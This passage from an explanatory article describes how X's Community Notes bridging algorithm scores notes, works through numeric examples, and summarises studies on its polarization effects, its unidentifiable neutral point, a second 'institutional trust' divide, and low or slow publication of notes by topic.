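r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

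The global mean, μ, measures how favourable ratings are overall. The rater intercept, i_u, is higher for people who approve of most notes. The last term multiplies the rater's factor by the note's factor, which are their positions on a single line. This raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, i_n, is the approval that the other terms can't explain, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

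Nobody tells the algorithm which end of the line is left-wing. It starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them all to make this total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reconstructs X's decisions using a version of the algorithm with these penalty weights. The algorithm penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it attributes approval to a shared viewpoint wherever possible.

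Suppose μ is 0.30, all rater intercepts are zero, and left-wing and right-wing raters have factors of 1 and −1. Six people all rate a note as helpful. If three come from each side, viewpoint can't explain their approval, and the note intercept is about 0.68. If all six are left-wing, the lowest-loss fit has a note factor of about 0.58 and an intercept of only 0.12.

In Bertani and colleagues' version, a note counts as helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes with intercepts between those values get the status "needs more ratings" and stay hidden from the public. The note with six left-wing supporters would therefore stay hidden even though nobody had rejected it. The algorithm also ignores notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who have rated fewer than ten notes.

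X's documentation, *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), describes a second way for a note to become "not helpful". At least three raters from each side must have judged it, its average rating must be 0.4 or lower on each side, and the mean of those two averages must be 0.3 or lower. X also runs separate versions of the model for some topics and for countries where Community Notes is new. Stewart and colleagues report that X normally locks a note's status after two weeks.

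### A worked example

Suppose left-wing and right-wing raters are equally common across Community Notes, but 80% of the people who rate notes A and B are left-wing. If 90% of these left-wing raters and 10% of the right-wing raters find note A helpful, it wins the raw vote with 74% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%), compared with 60% for note B.

To separate out viewpoint, we can use the same μ and rater factors as before and ignore the penalties. For note A, the formula has to give 0.90 for left-wing raters and 0.10 for right-wing ones:

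0.30 + i_n + f_n = 0.90 and 0.30 + i_n − f_n = 0.10

Adding the two equations gives an intercept of 0.20, and subtracting them gives a factor of 0.40. Both sides rate note B at 0.60, so its factor is zero and its intercept is 0.30.

| Note | Left-wing approval | Right-wing approval | Raw vote | Factor | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.30 |

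Note B now ranks above note A, although X would show neither because both intercepts are below 0.40. In this simplified version, the intercept depends on the average of the two sides' approval rates, so strong support from one side can partly make up for weak support from the other. A note that 100% of left-wing raters and 40% of right-wing raters found helpful would have an intercept of 0.40 and just qualify, but it would fail under max-min agreement with a 50% cut-off.

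### Where the neutral point lies

Note B's win depends on assuming that the whole pool is balanced. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* that ratings alone can't establish which viewpoint is neutral. In the example, zero on the line is halfway between the two sides. But if we moved zero towards the left-wing raters and raised note A's intercept to compensate, the formula would predict the same ratings. The ranking of any two notes with different slants can be reversed in this way.

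The penalties determine which of these equivalent solutions the algorithm chooses. Gamba and colleagues show that it places zero part of the way from the true neutral point to the average rater. If 80% of the whole pool is left-wing, the average rater's position is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. If the algorithm moves zero by a fraction *s* of that distance, note A's intercept becomes:

0.20 + 0.40 × 0.6 × s = 0.20 + 0.24s

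Note B's intercept stays at 0.30, so note A's is higher if *s* is more than about 0.42. If *s* is above about 0.83, note A also passes the publication threshold. The algorithm can therefore correct for a note that attracts mostly left-wing raters, but it only partly corrects for a rater pool that leans left overall.

The proof assumes that ratings contain no random variation and that neither side writes better notes on average. Gamba and colleagues argue that the noise in real data wouldn't solve the problem, since the algorithm fails even when the ratings fit its formula perfectly. A platform could fix the neutral point with outside information, such as some raters' self-reported politics. It would then have to defend that choice, much as a team with quotas has to defend its target population.

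### What changed when Twitter adopted bridging

Bertani and colleagues compared the 84% rule with the bridging algorithm that replaced it on Twitter on 28 February 2022. They call the older rule a majority rule, but it was the supermajority rule described above, under which a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive and not helpful if at most 29% were. They studied English-language notes from the eight months before the change and the seven months after it. After filtering, they had 4,139 notes and 2,196 raters from the first period, and 4,666 notes and 2,171 raters from the second, with some people rating in both.

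The bridging algorithm gave fewer notes a definite label than the older rule did, although its share of labelled notes rose over time. Its estimates of raters' and notes' positions also became less sharply divided into two camps. To check this without relying on those estimates, the researchers mapped who had approved or rejected whose notes and measured how neatly contributors split into two groups that approved of their own members' notes and rejected the other group's. This measure fell from 0.740 to 0.649, but the share of negative relationships between contributors rose from 32% to 39%.

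A banner in the rating screen had told contributors about the new rule, so some may have changed their ratings in response. But the number of people submitting ratings also roughly doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813, and other features of the platform may have changed. The estimated positions of people who rated in both periods also became less divided, so turnover is unlikely to explain the whole change. No comparison group kept the old rule, so the study can't establish that bridging caused the shift.

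The evidence on quality is weaker. Bertani and colleagues asked people recruited through Prolific to judge 160 notes, 80 from each period, with ten people per note. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The researchers also chose the notes at random, whatever their status, so the test compares the notes people wrote in each period. It can't show whether bridging was better than the older rule at choosing which notes to publish.

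### Two lines of disagreement

Community Notes places all raters on a single axis, but Andreou and Sirivianos found in *Two Fault Lines* (2026) that raters divide along at least two. They refitted the basic model with two factors instead of one for each rater and note, using 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters.

Adding factors nearly always helps a model fit the ratings it learned from, so the researchers tested the model on ratings they had held back, using a later, smaller release of the data. The second factor reduced the typical prediction error by 6%, and a third reduced it by only another 0.3%. They also fitted the model without any notes about Covid or the war in Ukraine. Each rater's second factor still helped predict how that person would rate notes on those subjects, so the factor isn't merely a label for the topic.

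Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Other research that compared X's factor with independent measures of ideology supports the first interpretation. The second interpretation is more tentative because it rests mainly on which topics lie furthest along the line, and the researchers did not measure anyone's trust directly. Part of the second division may also reflect differences between regions or languages.

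Note B illustrates why a second dividing line matters. Its 60% approval on both the left and the right could mean that most people in any group find it mildly useful. Or the note could cite a health agency and appeal to 90% of people who trust such agencies but only 30% of those who don't. If half of each political side trusts them, approval is still 60% on both sides. A model with only a left–right factor gives both kinds of note the same score.

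X rarely publishes Community Notes that divide raters along a second line besides left and right, even if they barely divide left from right. Among notes with at least 100 ratings and little left-right division, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the second line, compared with 11.7% of those that caused the most.

The missing factor doesn't fully explain this gap. When the researchers added the second factor, the divisive notes still had low intercepts, so X's current rule would leave most of them unpublished. Some may be less helpful. But the one-factor model doesn't capture that a particular group of people, from both left and right, finds the divisive notes helpful. X could use that information to require agreement both between left and right and between people who trust institutions and people who don't, which would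 probably hide more notes. It could instead require agreement across either divide, which would publish more. A note that pleased only the left could then qualify if people who trust institutions and people who don't both found it helpful.

### Missing and late notes

Every rule that requires broad agreement leaves some items unlabeled. In Andreou and Sirivianos's data, X published 10.85% of notes, and the share varied widely by subject.

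| Subject | Notes | Share published |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 80,515 | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 38,589 | 12.6% |
| Covid and vaccines | 45,692 | 9.0% |
| Elections | 127,544 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 26,955 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 100,619 | 6.3% |

Coverage can also be poor just before an election. In the three days before the 2024 US election, fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes reached helpful status, according to Poynter (2024). Only about 13% of the notes from that period were about the election.

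Many proposed notes are wrong, unnecessary or duplicates, so a low publication rate isn't necessarily a fault. It is a more serious problem when an accurate note stays hidden because one side rejects it. Suppose a note correctly says that a court found no evidence of fraud in an election, and 95% of left-wing raters but only 15% of right-wing raters find it helpful. In the simplified model, the note's intercept is 0.25, so it stays hidden. The formula doesn't include the court record, which can affect the result only by persuading raters.

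Stewart and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, which found that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never gained enough agreement to appear. The figure depends on which posts the group chose and which notes it judged accurate, but few election notes of any kind are published, so a substantial loss of accurate notes is plausible. Raters can also block accurate notes deliberately, and *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that the system is vulnerable to coordinated rating.

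Agreement also takes time. Bertani and colleagues cite earlier findings that only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever display one, and that displayed notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. If the rate of reposting keeps halving every six hours, about 95% of reposts will have happened by hour 26. Some notes appear much sooner, so the average share of reposts that precede a note is probably smaller.

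X adds a little of the delay on purpose. According to its documentation, every note waits at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and X can hold a note for up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status. Publishing faster would therefore mean showing more notes that X later withdraws. According to a public comment to Meta's Oversight Board (2025), X announced in November 2025 a trial of a new way to combine note scores, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly.

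In small languages, the main obstacle to publishing notes is a shortage of raters. X published 7.76% of notes in Greek, but Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that it would have published 11.68%, slightly above the global rate, if Greek notes had received as many ratings as notes elsewhere. Of the ten language groups they studied, only Hindi stayed below the global rate after this adjustment.

### Using experts and crowds together

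Bridging doesn't remove the need for professional fact-checkers, because volunteers sometimes rely on their work. Stewart and colleagues cite research in which at least 5% of English-language notes linked to a professional fact-check, as did 7% of published ones. In another report they cite, 8.3% of all proposed notes were published, compared with 12% of those that cited a professional fact-check. The citation may persuade sceptical raters, or fact-checkers may tend to choose claims that are easier to settle.

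These figures suggest that most notes could be written without professional fact-checks, but the loss could be greater for claims that volunteers can't investigate. Meta made that loss more likely when it ended its partnership with fact-checkers. Only 26.7% of the organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network received no money from Meta, and 30% expected to publish less after the partnership ended. Meta's replacement has the same gap as X's system. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, a note appears only if people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

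A platform could instead use both methods, first publishing notes that pass the bridging rule, then sending widely shared posts with unresolved notes to experts. This would keep the experts' list manageable and let them review some of the accurate notes that one side rejects. But it would also revive complaints of expert bias about the posts on which the parties disagree most.

For toxicity labels, there may be no outside evidence for an expert to check. A bridging rule would then label a comment offensive only if people on both sides objected to it. That would suit a platform that wants to remove only what nearly everyone condemns. But it could leave unlabelled some anti-Black posts that liberals find much more racist than conservatives do, whatever their effect on Black readers. The rule is also hard to apply with small panels, because a single person can easily change the estimate of how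 one side sees a text.

A team that trains a classifier must also decide what to do with items left without a winning label. If it discards them, the remaining data will contain far fewer political disputes. In Andreou and Sirivianos's figures, contributors wrote about 1.6 times as many notes on elections as on scams, but X published fewer than half as many election notes as scam notes. A classifier trained only on posts with published notes would have roughly 9,400 examples about elections and 21,900 about scams, and the election examples would mostly be those that divided people least.
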